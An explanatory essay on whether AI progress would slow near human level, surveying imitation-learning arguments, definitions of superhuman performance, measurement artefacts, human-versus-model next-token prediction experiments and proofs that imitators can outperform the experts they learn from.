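# Does AI progress slow down at human level?

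## What do the two sides claim, and what is "human level"?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and most AI agents, learned most of what they know from text that people wrote. Their progress might stop at human level, because that is the level of the examples they learn from, or it might continue past it. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, found hardly any discussion of this question. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, ask near the start whether progress will soon level off near human intelligence or continue to systems that outperform whole organisations of people.

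### How the systems learn

Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it, in many small steps, so that its outputs get better. The training signal is whatever determines, during training, which outputs count as better. A darts player gets a similar signal from seeing where the dart lands.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training a language model. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, and learns by comparing each prediction with the text that actually came next.

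Imitation learning means training a model to reproduce what a teacher, usually a person, did or wrote. Pretraining is imitation learning because people wrote nearly all the text used in it, so the model has millions of teachers of very uneven ability. Developers also train models on example answers that they pay people to write. Cunningham counts this as imitation too, with more weight on the paid writers, who are often not experts.

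Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward instead of from examples. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* illustrates this with a Pokémon video game, in which the program wins points for what it achieves and can replay the game potentially billions of times to find out what raises its score. A reward is verifiable when a program can compute it by checking the result, as a software test does with a piece of code. In self-play, a game program improves by playing against versions of itself, and the reward depends on whether it wins or loses.

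Human ratings fall somewhere between copying and scoring. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, then reward the model for producing the preferred kind. Cunningham distinguishes this from imitation because ratings draw on what people can recognise rather than what they can produce. For example, many people who can't make a good soup can still recognise one.

Current language models mix all of these. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the International AI Safety Report, work on improving the models increasingly focuses on post-training, the refinement that follows pretraining. So a claim about what happens to a pure imitator does not directly apply to the systems people use.

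### The two views

On the slowdown view, systems trained on human output improve more slowly near human level until another training signal takes over. The slowdown happens because the training material comes from people, so there is no reason to expect it in a system that never copied people.

On the non-event view, human level is an arbitrary point on the capability scale, and reaching it does not change the pace of progress. People who hold this view can accept that progress will slow somewhere, but they deny that the slowdown's location depends on the human range, the span of ability from a beginner to the best living expert at a task. If chips or money ran short in the year that models happened to match experts, progress would slow at human level, but this would not count against the non-event view, because the shortage would be the cause.

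Genewein and colleagues lean towards the non-event view. They do not expect AI to level off around human level, at least if one counts what many AI systems can do together. They leave open that a single system might level off near human level while large groups of such systems go well past it.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than any human. If progress slows near human level, people would have some time to live and work with AI about as capable as they are before much stronger AI arrived. If progress doesn't slow, AI could move through and beyond the human range as fast as it entered.

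### A ceiling, a stall or a change of slope

People who say that AI will "slow down at human level" can mean three different things. Suppose a system has been gaining 10 points a year on an open-ended test and has just reached 100, the score of a good expert. If it keeps up that pace, it will score 140 in four years. If human level is a hard ceiling, it will stay at 100 permanently. If progress stalls for three years and then resumes at the old pace, it will score 110 in four years. If progress permanently slows to 5 points a year, it will score 120.

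By year eight of the example, the middle two systems have switched order: the one that stalled is at 150 and the one on the gentler slope is at 140. A stall delays progress by a fixed number of years, while the delay from a gentler slope keeps growing unless something else speeds progress up again. Estimating how long takeoff would last therefore requires knowing whether to expect a stall or a gentler slope.

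The literature includes all three claims, a ceiling, a stall and a slowdown. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton come closest to claiming a ceiling. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they grant that imitating people reproduces many human abilities "to a competent level". The same sentence, quoted in full in the Substack essay *DeepMind built an AI that invents*, goes on to say that imitation in isolation "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence". Genewein and colleagues consider a stall as one possible outcome. They distinguish bottlenecks that would hold progress on a plateau for some years or longer from frictions that would only slow it, and say that it is hard to tell in advance which kind a given bottleneck will be. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that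 studies the effects of advanced AI, predicts a "one-time slowdown", explicitly not a halt, when training data has to become better than the human-quality ceiling, meaning the best data that developers can draw from human experts and the things they have made.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Silver and Sutton are writing about one method, imitation, rather than AI as a whole. Imitation could have a hard limit while overall AI progress only slows, or shows no visible change, if developers introduce reinforcement learning early enough. Silver and Sutton expect superhuman agents that learn mainly from experience.

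### Which human, and how many of them?

Cunningham gives four standards that a system might have to meet before anyone calls it superhuman. Write $a(q)$ for the correct answer to a question $q$, $c(q)$ for the computer's answer and $h_i(q)$ for the answer of person $i$ out of $n$ people, and let $E$ stand for the average over all questions. The computer's error is $E[(a-c)^2]$, the squared distance from the truth, averaged. It has to be no larger than one of these:

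- Weak, the average person's error: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i E[(a-h_i)^2]$
- Medium, the error of the averaged answer: $E\left[\left(a-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i\right)^2\right]$
- Strong, the error of the best single person: $\min_i E[(a-h_i)^2]$
- Super-strong, the error that remains if the best person on each question answers it: $E\left[\min_i (a-h_i)^2\right]$

A small example shows how much they can differ. Ana and Ben estimate the lengths of two roads, which are 50 and 80 kilometres long. Ana lives on the first road and answers 50 and 88. Ben lives on the second and answers 46 and 80. Ana's squared errors are 0 and 64, an average of 32, and Ben's are 16 and 0, an average of 8. The averages of their answers, 48 and 84, have squared errors of 4 and 16, an average of 10. A computer answers 53 and 83, for an average squared error of 9.

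| Standard | Human error to match | Computer, with an error of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (average person) | 20 | passes |
| Medium (averaged answer) | 10 | passes |
| Strong (best single person) | 8 | fails |
| Super-strong (best person on each question) | 0 | fails |

The computer beats the average person by a wide margin, and yet on either road there is somebody who knows better.

The four standards cannot all be ranked by difficulty. Cunningham notes that the medium and strong standards cannot be ranked in general, because a crowd's average answer is sometimes better and sometimes worse than its best member's. Nor can the medium and super-strong standards. If one person guesses a kilometre too high and another a kilometre too low, their average is exactly right, but each guess is a kilometre off. The super-strong standard also gets harder as more people take part, even if the newcomers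 only guess, because with enough guesses one will be close to the truth.

Real results split in the same way. Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 36 photographs of people's eyes, each with four words to choose from for the person's state of mind. Over 100 runs the model averaged 90% correct, against 71% for 17,680 people. The best person got every item right, and the model's best run reached 97%. The researchers then let randomly drawn groups of 5 to 90 people vote on each photograph. These groups reached an estimated 99.8%, while groups of repeated GPT-4o runs reached 95.9%. From the same data, one could report that AI had passed humans at reading emotions or that humans were still ahead. The perfect human score may be due to luck, though. Someone with a 93% chance of getting each photograph right has about a 7% chance of getting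 all 36 right, so among thousands of people a few will do so by chance.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, another Google DeepMind paper, mention the related difficulty of saying how uncertain a maximum is. They propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and reporting the share of the sample that a system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. Their main reference points are the median and the 99th percentile.

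Others define human level differently. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the best individual as its standard, and reports 189 wins and 67 losses in an online strategy game against the player whom the game's community regards as the best ever. The puzzle benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) has ten members of the public try each puzzle, ranks those who finish a level by how few actions they needed, and uses someone near the middle of that ranking, such as the third of five, as the human standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that defining AGI as matching human performance leaves whoever claims a system is AGI to choose the tests, how to combine them, and what counts as success.

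People with better tools also become more capable, so the level of human performance changes over time. To keep the standard fixed, Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent if it reliably beats groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

AI abilities are also uneven. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, while the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by heise online, describes general-purpose models that fail at counting objects. Such systems don't reach human level on a single date. The forum post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* recommends dropping the term for reasons like these, and adds that no human would qualify if it meant being best at everything.

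The slowdown view narrows the choice of "human level" somewhat. If progress slows because AI learns by copying people, the slowdown should appear near the level of whoever produced the training data, which may be hobbyists in one field and leading specialists in another. The average person's score could easily be the wrong place to look for it.

### Bends that come from the scale

Suppose three successive models answer 90%, 95% and 97.5% of a test correctly. The gains are 5 points and then 2.5, so a chart of the scores seems to level off. But each model makes half as many errors as the one before (10%, 5% and 2.5%), so a chart of the error rate on a logarithmic scale is a straight line. Both charts are accurate. Whether progress is slowing depends on whether its natural unit is a point of accuracy or a halving of the error rate, and the data do not determine which.

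Games show the same effect. An Elo rating is a scale of playing strength on which a given gap between two players means a given expected score; a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. A program that starts level with a human champion and gains a steady 200 points a year will score 50% against that champion at first, then 76%, 91% and 97%. The rating climbs in a straight line while the winning rate flattens. (The Generals.io agent's 189 wins in 256 games amount to a lead of about 180 points.)

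Comparisons with a human population are especially prone to this. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that claims of human level depend on the benchmark and on which people took it, often whoever was easy to recruit. They propose to grade each task by the share $p$ of the world's population that would succeed at it, with the level $L=-\log_B p$. If $B$ is 10, one person in ten can do a level 1 task, one in a hundred a level 2 task and one in a thousand a level 3 task. A system that climbs one level a year makes steady progress on this scale, but its percentile among humans goes from 90 to 99 to 99.9, so its progress appears to be coming to a stop. No percentile can exceed 100, so a chart of percentiles must go flat at the top of the human range however fast the system is improving.

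Errors in an answer key can also make progress appear to slow. If people wrote the key and 3% of it is wrong, a system that is always right scores 97%, and its measured error stops halving just when it has become better than the people who wrote the test. Cunningham adds that for some tasks human judgement is correct by definition. A sentence means what readers take it to mean, so a comprehension test leaves little room to score above humans, and a plateau on such a test is not evidence about AI progress.

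Whether progress appears to slow also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If a capability improves by the same amount each year, each improvement may therefore need ten times the effective compute of the last. The same progress could look steady when plotted against time but show sharply diminishing returns when plotted against effective compute, for reasons unrelated to human level.

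## Why might learning from people stall near human level?

All of those bends come from how people plot progress. On the slowdown view, progress itself would slow near human level because of how language models learn.

### Running out of better writing to copy

In December 2023, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that a language model fresh from pretraining should improve more slowly once its answers are about as good as the best human ones. Such a model can explain physics or invent recipes because it emulates what people write about physics and food. He thinks the usual argument for the non-event view therefore fails for these models. That argument holds that nothing is special about human ability, so an AI that improves quickly as it approaches human level in some field will probably keep improving quickly far past it.

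He describes what the model emulates as a series of approximations:

- The actual model, which learned from a limited collection of text with limited computing power.
- The best model that anyone could train on the text that exists, using a better network and, say, all the world's computers for a year.
- The true distribution of human writing, meaning the probability of every possible continuation of every text. One can picture it as what people would write across many slightly different versions of the world, including some slightly in the future.

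Each item approximates the one below it. Cotton-Barratt compares current models to a drunk version of the best learnable model, and each stronger model to a slightly more sober version.

An invented example shows why this would produce a bend. Suppose that doctors' written answers are wrong on 10% of a set of medical questions, and that a model adds its own mistakes on another 40%. If each new generation halves the model's own mistakes, its total error falls from 50% to 30%, 20%, 15% and 12.5%. The engineers do equally well each time, but the total error approaches 10% rather than zero. A logarithmic scale straightened the curve when the whole error kept halving, but it doesn't straighten this one, so the slowdown is not just an effect of the chart.

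A system that learned the true distribution of human writing might still exceed human level, though. To predict perfectly what anybody would write next, it would need something like a model of every writer, and Cotton-Barratt thinks it would probably know a lot about the world, perhaps more than humanity does. It might be able to tell which untested scientific theories are likely to work out. He doubts that it could do the same for radically new technology. If a text starts to describe a wholly unfamiliar science, it is more likely to be fiction or a mistake than a report from a more advanced world, and a good predictor would continue it as fiction.

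The best learnable model would fall well short of that. Cotton-Barratt's example is a sentence that gives the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one. People who write such sentences mostly get the answer from a computer, so the true distribution favours the right number. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text, so if it had to produce the answer at once, it would almost always get it wrong.

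He makes an exception for abilities that belong to the training process, such as how well a model learns a language or generalises a pattern. Engineers improve these by designing better algorithms, and human examples don't limit them, so the argument that nothing is special about human level still works there. It doesn't work for abilities the model picks up from the text, such as knowing the law or giving strategic advice.

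One reader objected that the limit of text prediction is superintelligence, and that the training text already includes program output that no person could have produced unaided. Cotton-Barratt replied that he expects the trend to break near human level but was not predicting a ceiling. He expects the break because the mechanism behind the trend stops working, and the mechanisms that replace it "probably move a bit slower". The replacements he had in mind were further training against some measure of success, and software that calls a model many times and combines the results. He thought either could lead to strong superintelligence. His argument gives a reason to expect a change of mechanism near human level, but the size of the slowdown depends on how good the replacements are and how early developers start using them.

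### Imitating a mind without understanding the world

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI safety, has described a different route to a stall, an "imitation plateau". It depends on the learning-theory concept of realizability. A problem is realizable for a learner if the learner can represent the true rule.

Suppose a grain trader buys whenever the price has fallen three days in a row, and otherwise waits. A program that can represent only rules about the last three days' prices can represent this rule, so the trader's behaviour is realizable for it, and after enough examples it will predict every purchase. The grain market is not realizable for the program, because prices depend on harvests, wars and the decisions of millions of people. By copying the trader, the program can trade as well as the trader does, and so benefit from the trader's thirty years of experience.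 But to do better, it would have to learn from the market itself, and it can't be counted on to do that if its learning method is reliable only on realizable problems.

Kosoy suggests that human minds may be to AI what the trader is to this program. With enough computing power, a learning algorithm could learn to imitate a mind well while the rest of the world remained far beyond its reach. AI of nearly human ability could then arrive while researchers still lacked important ingredients of general intelligence. Developers might make such AI superhuman in limited ways by running it faster than a brain, removing some of the noise from human behaviour, or imitating a person on a good day. Companies would automate work everywhere, but AI would not get much smarter until somebody supplied the missing ingredients. One of these may be continued learning, since imitation may capture what a person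 knows at one moment but not how that person works out new things over several months.

One reply is that imitation researchers can do research. Developers could run many of them at high speed, have them write out their reasoning step by step, and train a better model on the result. Developers could also have the imitators look for the missing ingredients. Kosoy agreed that the plateau might be short for this reason. Training a model usually takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer with enough to train the first human-level imitator could probably also run it at faster than human speed.

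Kosoy had two reasons to think the plateau might last longer. Few people are good AI researchers, so there is much less material from which to imitate one than to imitate an average office worker. And the longer a stretch of work is, the more outside events influence it, so a learner may need many more examples to imitate a month of coherent thought than an hour of it. If Kosoy is right, AI could automate a large share of ordinary jobs and still be poor at AI research, the one job that would end the plateau.

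Kosoy's argument shows how a plateau could happen, but it gives no evidence that current algorithms are good at learning minds and bad at learning the world.

### Copying costs less than discovering

The third argument for a slowdown is that learning what people already know is easier than discovering something new. Schoolchildren can learn calculus in a year or two, but inventing it was much harder. Human language is a compressed record of what people found out by observing and experimenting, and a model that trains on it gets the results without repeating the work. To go beyond what people know, AI has to observe and experiment for itself, and each new piece of knowledge takes more work.

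The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares learning from people to economic growth. A poor country can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere, while a country at the technological frontier has to invent new ones and grows more slowly. Ord expects "at least a slow-down in the learning curve" when language models reach the top of the human range and have no better techniques left to copy. In his account, game programs trained by reinforcement learning passed through the human range without slowing, though each was good at very little besides its own game.

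Ord also estimates how much a model can learn from each kind of training. A token is the unit of text that a language model predicts, usually a word or part of a word. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, so a model can learn at most that much from each token in pretraining. Once the model can guess much of the text, it learns less from each token, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

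In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is 1 bit when $p$ is 50%, about 0.47 bits when it is 90%, and 0.08 bits when it is 99%. An attempt that runs to 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, some 30,000 times less than pretraining. For long software tasks that take a million tokens, the gap is a hundred times larger again.

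These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against relying on them too heavily. Developers can give partial credit instead of just a pass or fail. The bits also differ in value, because whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters, while much of pretraining goes toward details like the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

Even a very large gap in efficiency might not slow progress permanently. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computing power for the same gain, a chart of ability against the logarithm of computing power would shift sideways but keep its slope, so progress would stall and then resume. The slope would be permanently gentler only if efficiency kept falling. That may happen, because developers are training models on longer and longer tasks, and each doubling of an attempt's length halves the information per token.

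Ord makes the related claim that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by making them produce longer and more expensive answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has questioned whether models need to discover anything to pass human level. He argues that a model that predicts people well must have learned how their thoughts and characters shape what they write. If asked what someone with much more insight than any living person would do, it might therefore extrapolate correctly. He expects this to work to a fair degree but not indefinitely. Extrapolation could plausibly give a model better judgement than any one writer,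 but it is much less likely to give it new facts about proteins, because it can't supply the results of experiments that nobody has run.

### Predicting text is harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) published the best-known reply to all these arguments, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a few weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, was answering people who thought that a model trained on human text could not become smarter than the humans who wrote it.

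His reply depends on how pretraining scores a model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and if it gave probability $p$ to the one that came next, its penalty is $-\log_2 p$ bits. The penalty is 15.6 bits if the model assigns equal probability to 50,000 tokens, 2.3 bits if it gives the right token 20%, and zero if it gives the right token 100%. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty, called the loss.

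Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors: 10403, 101, 103. The author only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but a reader must factor 10403 to predict the numbers that follow it. With primes of several hundred digits, a computer can do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, while factoring the product is so hard that much of the world's encryption has relied on that difficulty. Even the person who made the list couldn't predict the factors from the products alone. A model as capable as the author is therefore still penalized on such text, so training still rewards a more capable model.

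Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. An author may spend days on a passage that a model must predict word by word. People also make mistakes, and predicting which mistake someone will make requires knowing things about them that they don't know themselves. He compares the model to an actress who reproduces her character's errors but is less error-prone than the character.

The comparison with the actress also shows a limit of the reply, since a predictor that knows better will still write an error if the error is what would have come next. A commenter under the post gave the example of chess. A future model trained only on games between people would learn how the world champion would play, mistakes included, and then lose to Stockfish, a chess program built to win. Another commenter suggested putting the result of each game before the moves in the training text, so that one could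 write "white wins" and let the model fill in a game that fits. The first commenter granted that this might beat the best human but thought it would still be pattern matching on human games, with nothing like Stockfish's strength. There are proofs about how far such an imitator can surpass the people it learns from, but the exchange shows that a model's knowledge and its output can have different limits.

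### A hard task does not make a capable student

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that models like GPT would become much smarter than humans in the limit, but he doubted that the difficulty of the task is much evidence about models well short of that limit. For example, in a game of rock-paper-scissors where you see your opponent's move in advance but in encrypted form, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games is only guessing and hasn't learned to break the encryption.

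Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, replied under Yudkowsky's post on 9 April 2023. He too agreed that text prediction isn't capped at human level, but he rejected Yudkowsky's argument for it. Yudkowsky had called it a "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being a human. Kulveit answered that human brains also work by predicting, in their case sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. He gave the example of a friend who had worked on the discovery of the Higgs boson, for which a brain has to predict the combined results of vast numbers of particle collisions.

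In Kulveit's view, people and GPT differ in the data they receive, the way they are built and the resources they have. Every predictor has limited resources, so it uses them where they reduce its errors most. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, and would gain a great deal if they could, but that doesn't imply they will learn how. A model has little to gain from working out which nonsense word somebody will invent next. Random human mistakes are not worth predicting either. For systematic mistakes, the prediction method that uses the fewest resources is often to reproduce the thinking that led to them. A model that uses this method ends up thinking like a person where people go wrong, which is roughly what the slowdown view implies.

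*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares language models with brains using active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which a mind both predicts its surroundings and acts on them. It concludes that the models fit the theory in most respects but lack a tight feedback loop between acting in the world and perceiving what the action did. A person can correct a false belief about stoves by touching one, but during pretraining a model gets a correction only if somebody wrote about it.

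The dispute came up again when members of the forum LessWrong reviewed the posts of 2023. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained that readers had rewarded a famous author for reaching a correct conclusion through an invalid argument. A defender answered that Yudkowsky only needed to show that the training objective continues to reward improvement beyond human level, and that his examples do show this. Both can be right. The examples refute the claim that training stops rewarding improvement once a model matches the people who wrote its training text, but they don't show how fast the model will improve after that, which is the subject of the slowdown view.

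### Text that no human mind produced

The emulation argument assumes that the text comes from people. People typed or uploaded nearly all of it, but they didn't always determine what it contained. The forum post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of games between two copies of Stockfish. A person may have put the moves on the internet, but a model can predict them well only by playing chess at Stockfish's level. Commenters added records of share prices and the results sections of scientific papers, which report experiments that nobody would have run if they could have predicted the outcome. Server logs, instrument readings and program output are other examples.

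Human level has no significance for this kind of text, because the model is not learning from people. For the same reason, a model that learns from it is not evidence against the slowdown view, which concerns skills copied from people. The importance of such text depends on how much it contributes to the abilities people care about, and there is reason to think it contributes little at present. Training weighs every token equally, so a few million chess moves among trillions of words have only a slight effect on the model. Much of this text is also practically unpredictable. For example, most of what a model will learn from a table of share prices is how much they usually move.

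The post claims only that a language model could play superhuman chess even though people wrote the internet, unless the model's design prevents it. One commenter noted that, at that time, training on a good collection of chess moves had not produced even human-level play without something like reinforcement learning.

### People against models at predicting the next word

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two tests of how good people are at the task that language models train on. The work was done mostly at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Earlier claims that people were better than language models had rested on weak evidence. The most cited figure came from asking people how human various sentences sounded, and then extending a curve far beyond the data.

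In the first test, players worked through random passages from web pages, guessing each next token and then seeing the right answer. Sixty people, some of them laboratory staff and advisers and the rest recruited online at $30 an hour, made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, a model less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the blog post that first reported the experiment, gave GPT-3's score as 49%.

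Part of the gap comes from the format, because tokens are often fragments of words and the players had not studied how the software splits words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether this was because fragments had confused people or because the filter removed rare names, which models know better. Pooling people's guesses may not help them much. In an earlier experiment with a podcast transcript, the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

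A single best guess is not quite what models train to produce, so the second test tried to measure the probabilities that people have in mind. Nobody can state 50,000 probabilities, but people can compare two words. Write $h(y)$ for the probability that a person gives to the correct token $y$. Since all the probabilities add up to one,

$$h(y)=\left(\sum_x \frac{h(x)}{h(y)}\right)^{-1}$$

where the sum runs over every possible token $x$, including $y$. If "cat" is correct, "dog" seems half as likely and "eel" a quarter as likely, and nothing else is possible, then the person gives "cat" a probability of $1/(1+0.5+0.25)$, or 57%. The researchers estimated the full sum from a sample of likely tokens, which a small language model supplied. Fifty-four people took part, and 1,640 comparisons came from those who finished a whole set of questions: 19 people answered a set of 40, and 11 answered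 a set of 80. For each comparison they chose one of eleven probabilities between 1% and 99%.

The result is usually given as perplexity, which is $2^L$ for an average loss of $L$ bits. A perplexity of 16 means that the predictor is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. People scored worse than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters (adjustable numbers). This second test is the weaker of the two because it treats all the players as if they shared one set of beliefs, some players found the scoring hard to follow, and the measure gives worse scores to people who are bad at putting numbers on their confidence.

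There is no sign that models slowed down when they reached human level on this task. Models practise on billions or trillions of words and people had only an afternoon, which would make this an unfair comparison of talent for learning, but it matters less for whether progress slows at human level. Shlegeris and colleagues also tested three models of increasing size on a different collection of text, and the models got accuracies of 48%, 55% and 58% on passages held out from training. Even the smallest model was well above the human score, so we can't tell from these figures what happened as models passed human level, but larger models kept improving beyond it.

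### Does skill at prediction become skill at tasks?

Superhuman prediction does not necessarily bring superhuman ability, so it is not in itself evidence against a slowdown at human level. In 2019, GPT-2 was already better than people at predicting text, but people still wrote far more coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing well requires only one reasonable continuation, while predicting well requires knowing all the plausible continuations and how likely each is, including details that no reader would notice.

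Much of the skill therefore goes into things few people want from a model. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* mentions guessing sentence structure and word choice, and suggests that prediction is a rather inefficient way to train a useful model and beats other methods only because the data are so cheap. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post gave the example of a sentence beginning "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People care whether the model knows the country, but training gives the same weight to whether it guessed "rainy".

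Recent evidence suggests that memory accounts for much of the models' advantage. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) compares models with human readers, who slow down at words they don't expect. Until about 2022, models that were better at predicting text also better predicted where readers slow down. Since then, models that are better at predicting text have been worse at predicting where readers slow down, because the newest models predict words that surprise people. The gap is especially wide for proper names. For example, a model can predict "Tupelo" as Elvis Presley's birthplace, which many readers never learned or have forgotten.

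Oh and Linzen attribute this partly to exposure. A typical English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while the language model Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, about 150,000 times as many. Models also have access to all of the current text, so they can recall a minor character from hundreds of pages back in a novel. Unlike people, they predict the repetition almost perfectly when a passage repeats word for word. None of this requires better reasoning than a person's, but it makes a model useful in ways that no one person can match, since nobody has read that much.

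These results fit the exception that Cotton-Barratt made. Models are trained directly to predict the next word, with no person as the standard, and they passed human level without stopping. They learn skills like explaining the law or planning an experiment from text that demonstrates those skills at the level of whoever wrote it. The experiments therefore support the non-event view for prediction but provide little evidence about law or science.

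In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano proposed a test that compares two ways of using a model to forecast how a news story will turn out. One asks the model to predict the outcome directly, and the other asks it to predict what a person would write while thinking the matter through step by step. If the direct forecasts are better, the model has knowledge of its own that it uses to predict people. If the imitated reasoning gives better forecasts, an important part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people worked out, and that part should improve more slowly as the supply of better human reasoning runs out. In 2023 Christiano thought that each method was better in some respects, and that imitating human steps was more useful for most economically valuable work. He expected copied reasoning to become almost useless to a sufficiently strong predictor, but thought that AI would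 transform the world well before predictors became that strong.

In the LessWrong review, one reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the limits of a pure text predictor an academic question for 2024, because developers were supplementing prediction with human ratings, machine-written training data and other methods.

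## How far can an imitator outperform the people it copies?

A model trained only to imitate people can score higher than any of them. Researchers have shown this in chess and in tests with invented facts, and have proved some of the conditions under which it happens, but they have also found limits to the gains.

### Copying a group exactly

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for the case in which a model trained only to imitate a group of experts scores higher than the best of them. Suppose there are $k$ experts, and expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$. A model that learns from all of them equally, with unlimited data, ends up with the average of their probabilities:

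$$\hat f(y|x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

Write $R(f)$ for the average reward that $f$ earns on a set of test questions, such as the share it gets right. Transcendence means that

$$R(\hat f)>\max_i R(f_i)$$

Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1 is that a model never outperforms the best expert it copies if it draws its answers in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. This is equivalent to picking an expert at random for each question and giving that expert's answer, so the model's expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's. If three chess players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a model that copies the group exactly finds it 60% of the time.

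### Always giving the most common answer

Developers can make a model favour its most probable answers by lowering a setting called the temperature, $\tau$. In Zhang and colleagues' version, an answer with learned probability $q_y$ gets the new probability

$$\frac{e^{q_y/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}e^{q_{y'}/\tau}}$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, the model puts all of the probability on its most probable answer, which is the one that would win if the experts voted. According to Proposition 2, low-temperature sampling achieves transcendence exactly when the winner of this vote beats the best expert.

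Suppose every player in a group plays the right move 60% of the time and each of four wrong moves 10% of the time. The right move is six times as common as any single mistake, so an imitator that always plays the group's most common move is almost always right. Even a vote among 25 such players would pick the right move more than 99% of the time.

Now suppose the players also share a misconception that leads them all to the same wrong move in 30% of positions. Each player is right in 60% of the remaining positions, or 42% overall. The copy is right in nearly all of the remaining positions, so it scores about 70% overall and beats every player by about 28 points. It can't exceed 70%, because training on more games from the same players would only reinforce the same wrong moves.

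| Players | Each player | Copy that draws in proportion | Copy that plays the most common move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors only | 60% | 60% | almost 100% |
| Shared misconception in 30% of positions | 42% | 42% | 70% |
| Same misconception, but 90% right elsewhere | 63% | 63% | 70% |

In the last row, the players are much more careful but still hold the misconception. Their score rises by 21 points, but the copy's doesn't change because the vote had already removed the careless mistakes. An imitator of this kind improves only when its teachers stop making errors that most of them share.

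Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model sampled at low temperature outperforms the people it copies in two special cases. In the first, it copies a single expert who knows the best answer but sometimes answers at random. In the second, it copies a group whose members are each perfect in their own area and guess at random elsewhere. With two such players, ten legal moves and half of the positions in each player's area, each player is right 55% of the time, and the copy is right every time. Both proofs assume that mistakes are random, but real people often make the same mistakes as one another.

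*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), which is about combining language models, includes a formula for what shared errors cost. Each voter answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $\alpha$, and a correlation $\rho$ links the hidden scores that determine who gets it wrong. As the number of voters grows without limit, the majority's error rate approaches

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

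where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If voters are right 60% of the time and $\rho$ is 0.01, the majority is eventually wrong on only 0.6% of questions. If $\rho$ is 0.25, it is wrong on 31% however many people vote.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a real example of majority voting among 15 language models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Language models learn from much the same text, so their errors may overlap more than those of 15 lawyers would.

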